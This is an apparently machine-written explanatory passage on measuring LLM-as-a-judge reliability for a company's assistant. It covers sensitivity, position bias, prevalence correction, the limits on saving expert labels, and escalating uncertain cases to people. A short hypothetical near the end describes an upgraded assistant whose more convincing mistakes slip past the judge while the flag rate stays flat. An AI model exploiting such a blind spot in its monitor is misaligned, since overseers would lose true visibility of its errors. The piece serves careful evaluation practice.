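| 80% | 98% | 59 | 68% | 10 | 10 hours |
| 96% | 80% | 238 | 20% | 2 | 40 hours |

When flaws are rare, specificity largely determines how much people have to read and how often a flagged answer is actually flawed. Sensitivity determines how many flaws the judge misses. The company can't easily check how many were missed by reading a sample of unflagged answers later. If it read 50 of the 865 at random, it would have a 55% chance of finding none of the 10 missed flaws.

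### Swapping the order and other minimum checks

If the judge compares two answers, the company should run every pair again with the order swapped and treat any verdict that changes as undecided. Even MiniMax M2.7, one of the stronger judges that Yang and colleagues tested, changed 14.7% of its verdicts on the LLMBar pairs.

Norman and colleagues include this test among five checks that they recommend as a minimum before anyone deploys a judge:

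1. Report Cohen's kappa or a similar statistic alongside raw agreement, and treat it as the main result.
2. Show each pair of answers in both orders and measure position bias.
3. Run the judge at least three times on the same items, with its randomness setting at zero and without letting the software reuse stored replies.
4. Use at least two benchmarks, one based on people's preferences and one on correct answers.
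5. If the judge's consistency is above 0.95, confirm that its position bias is below 0.10 before calling it reliable.

On the 1,000 answers, the judge agrees with the experts 89.5% of the time, but its kappa is only about 0.39.

However, the list doesn't require a test on the company's own work, which public benchmarks can't replace. It also allows a position bias of 0.10, which seems generous because a judge could then pick one position 60% of the time. The company should also count how many individual verdicts change when the order of the answers changes.

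Yang and colleagues add that testers should save the judge's raw replies and record whether the software could read each verdict. If the software couldn't read 30 of the 1,000 and treated them as unflagged, the company would think the judge had approved 30 answers that had no usable verdict.

### Estimating how many answers are flawed

After the test, the company may want to track its assistant's mistakes from month to month without labelling another 1,000 answers. The judge's flag rate is a poor measure of those mistakes. The judge flagged 13.5% of answers when only 5% were flawed, and it would have flagged 10% if none were.

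Reporting raw figures like this is nevertheless common, according to Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. They recommend a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect medical test. The judge's flags come from flawed answers that it catches and sound answers that it flags by mistake:

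flag rate = flaw rate × sensitivity + (1 − flaw rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the flaw rate gives

flaw rate = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the 1,000 answers, this is

(0.135 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.035 / 0.70 = 5%

If the judge flags 17% of answers the next month, the estimated flaw rate is 10%. Flags would have grown by only a quarter while flawed answers doubled.

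The estimate also needs a margin of error. The flag rate comes from a sample, and so do the sensitivity and specificity. Lee and colleagues combine all three sources of uncertainty. Write f for the flag rate among n new answers, r for the estimated flaw rate, and se and sp for the sensitivity and specificity measured on m₁ flawed and m₀ sound answers. Apart from small adjustments that improve the interval when samples are small, the variance of the estimate is

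[f(1 − f)/n + r² × se(1 − se)/m₁ + (1 − r)² × sp(1 − sp)/m₀] / (se + sp − 1)²

If the judge flags 135 of 1,000 new answers, the formula gives a 95% interval of about 1% to 9%, based on the 50 flawed and 950 sound answers from the original test. The denominator here is 0.7². For a judge with a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 50%, it would be 0.1², so small measurement errors would dominate the result.

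An interval of 1% to 9% is wide for so much work. Experts could get an equally precise estimate by labelling about 110 of the new answers and counting the flawed ones. Even if the judge graded unlimited new answers, its corrected estimate would be only as precise as one from about 250 fresh labels. However, the company can reuse its original labels every month, while direct counting needs new ones each time.

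Lee and colleagues work out when a given number of expert labels is better used to measure the judge than to count flaws directly. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, measuring the judge is better only when both exceed about 85%, assuming half the answers are flawed. By the same formula, both must exceed about 96% when only 5% of answers are flawed. None of the seven judges they tested on human preferences between chatbot answers was good enough, but GPT-4.1 mini was good enough on an easier benchmark.

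### How many expert labels can a judge save?

A better approach is to count flaws directly and use the judge to adjust the count. Suppose the judge reads 10,000 new answers and flags 13.5% of them. Experts label 200 of these at random and find that 6% are flawed, and the judge flagged 15% of the same 200. The labelled answers therefore contain slightly more flags than usual, and probably slightly more flaws. The adjusted estimate is

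6% + 0.28 × (13.5% − 15%) ≈ 5.6%

The multiplier of 0.28 reflects how closely this judge's flags follow real flaws. For a useless judge it would be zero, and the experts' count would stay unchanged. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) shows that methods of this kind give tighter estimates than the simple correction. *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (2025) found that, in tests on four sets of short texts, two such methods did better on average than a small number of expert labels alone.

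Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it judges, any such method can at best halve the number of expert labels needed for a given precision. This holds however many answers the judge reads.

The proof has two parts. Let ρ be the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the experts' labels. Dorner and colleagues first show that adding the judge's verdicts can make a set of labels worth at most

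1 / (1 − ρ²)

times as many labels. They then show that ρ² can't exceed one half if the judge's verdicts are right at least half the time but no more often than the assistant's answers are. The factor is therefore at most 2.

In the worked example, the assistant's answers are sound 95% of the time and the judge's verdicts are right 89.5% of the time, so the theorem applies. ρ² is about 0.20, which gives a factor of 1.25, so the experts' 200 labels with unlimited help from the judge are worth at most 250 labels without it. The limit is this low because the judge made 105 mistakes on the original 1,000 answers, while the assistant made only 50. Most of the judge's flags are mistakes, so the number of flags is only weak evidence of how many answers are flawed.

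The theorem assumes that each answer is simply right or wrong, that the experts label a random sample, and that the method gives the correct flaw rate on average. It also assumes that the method doesn't use the content of the questions, for instance to predict which are hard. Letting the judge give a probability instead of a yes or no helps somewhat, but Dorner and colleagues prove a similar limit for the adjustment method described above.

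A judge that is more accurate than the assistant can save more. If it makes half as many mistakes as the assistant, the limit on the saving rises from a factor of 2 to 4. In this example, the judge's mistakes would have to fall from 105 to 25. Such accuracy is most plausible where checking is much easier than answering, or where a strong model judges a weak one. In experiments with yes-or-no verdicts on general-knowledge questions and chatbot comparisons, the saving exceeded a factor of 2 only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B.

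This is a problem for anyone testing the newest models, because the best available judge may be no more accurate than the model under test. Without correction, the judge's scores can even rank models in the wrong order. Dorner and colleagues show that a judge with 85% accuracy is certain to rank two models correctly only if their true scores differ by more than 30 points, but leading models often differ by just a few.

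The theorem covers measuring how often an assistant is wrong, not finding which answers are wrong. Although the same judge adds little to the experts' count, reviewers can use it to find 40 of 50 flawed answers by reading 135 answers instead of 1,000.

### Retesting when either model changes

When the company replaces the judge, it can test the new one on the answers its experts have already labelled. If it replaces the assistant, the experts need to label the new assistant's answers, because a judge's sensitivity and specificity can depend on which assistant produced the answers.

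*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) describes a case in which correcting the judges' verdicts made the error worse. Two judges marked answers to biology questions by two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen's, but the judges' raw verdicts put it about 12 points lower. Both judges were much worse at assessing Gemma's answers than Qwen's. When Fiedler corrected the verdicts using one set of error rates for both models, Gemma appeared to be 22 or 33 points behind, depending on the judge.

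The same thing could hide a more persuasive assistant. Suppose the company upgrades to a model whose answers are flawed 7% of the time instead of 5%, but whose mistakes are more convincing, so that the judge's sensitivity falls from 80% to 60%. If its specificity stays at 90%, the judge flags

0.07 × 0.60 + 0.93 × 0.10 = 13.5%

of the answers, exactly as before. The company's monthly chart wouldn't move, although the number of missed flaws per 1,000 answers had risen from 10 to 28.

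Norman and colleagues warn that providers sometimes update the models they host without announcing it. Rerunning the judge on the same labelled answers every month would reveal a change in the judge. The company could also get some warning of a large change in the assistant by labelling a few dozen new answers each month. It should save the experts' reasons and their written instructions as well. *EuroExec* (2026), a test of AI on executives' decisions, notes that such a test becomes harder to extend to newer models as the organisation loses access to the original experts.

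### Sending uncertain cases to a person

A company doesn't have to act on every verdict. In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) developed a method that accepts a judge's verdict only when the judge is confident enough, and otherwise passes the case to a stronger judge. If the strongest judge isn't confident enough either, the method gives no verdict, and a company could send the case to a person.

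The method needs a good measure of the judge's confidence, and the judge's own stated confidence isn't one. When GPT-4 Turbo chose between pairs of chatbot answers, it matched people's choices 72% of the time, but its stated confidence was off by about 22 percentage points on average. Jung and colleagues instead ran the judge several times, each time with different examples of people's choices, and averaged the probabilities it gave to each option. This cut the average error to about 10 points.

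They then used about 500 human labels to decide how much confidence to require. Suppose the company wants accepted verdicts to match people's choices at least 85% of the time, which allows at most 15% disagreement. It starts with a very strict confidence threshold and lowers it step by step. At one step, the judge is confident enough on 300 of the labelled pairs and disagrees with people on 40 of them, or 13%. Because the true rate could plausibly be about 16%, the company has to keep the previous, stricter threshold.

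Allowing for chance in this way made the method much more likely to meet its target. With a target of 85% on real chatbot conversations, it accepted verdicts on 63% of the pairs and met the target in 91% of 1,000 repeated trials. Using GPT-4 alone, without adjusting the observed disagreement rate for chance, covered about as many pairs but met the target in only 54% of trials. Without any threshold, GPT-4 matched people's choices about 78% of the time.

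A company using the method would still have to send 37% of these pairs to people, and those pairs would be the harder ones. When several people labelled each pair, an average of 90% chose the majority answer on pairs that the method accepted, compared with 82% on those it left undecided. Running each judge five times made the method cost nearly three times as much as asking GPT-4 once about every pair. With one run per judge, it cost about a third less than GPT-4 and still covered 61% of the pairs.

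The guarantee assumes that new cases resemble the labelled ones, although it held when Jung and colleagues tested it on answers from models missing from the labelled set. It also assumes that the judge disagrees with people less often as its confidence rises, which *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* points out isn't always true.

When flaws are rare, the company should set a limit on missed flaws rather than a target for overall agreement, since a judge that flagged none of the 1,000 answers would still reach 95% agreement. It should also use the judge's confidence to decide which unflagged answers people should read. Suppose 6 of the 10 missed flaws are among the 100 unflagged answers on which the judge was least confident. Adding those 100 to the reviewers' pile raises their work from 22.5 to about 39 hours and gives them a chance to catch 46 flawed answers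 instead of 40. Each extra flaw takes nearly three hours of reading, which is worthwhile if the alternative is telling a chief executive to invest in the wrong brand.
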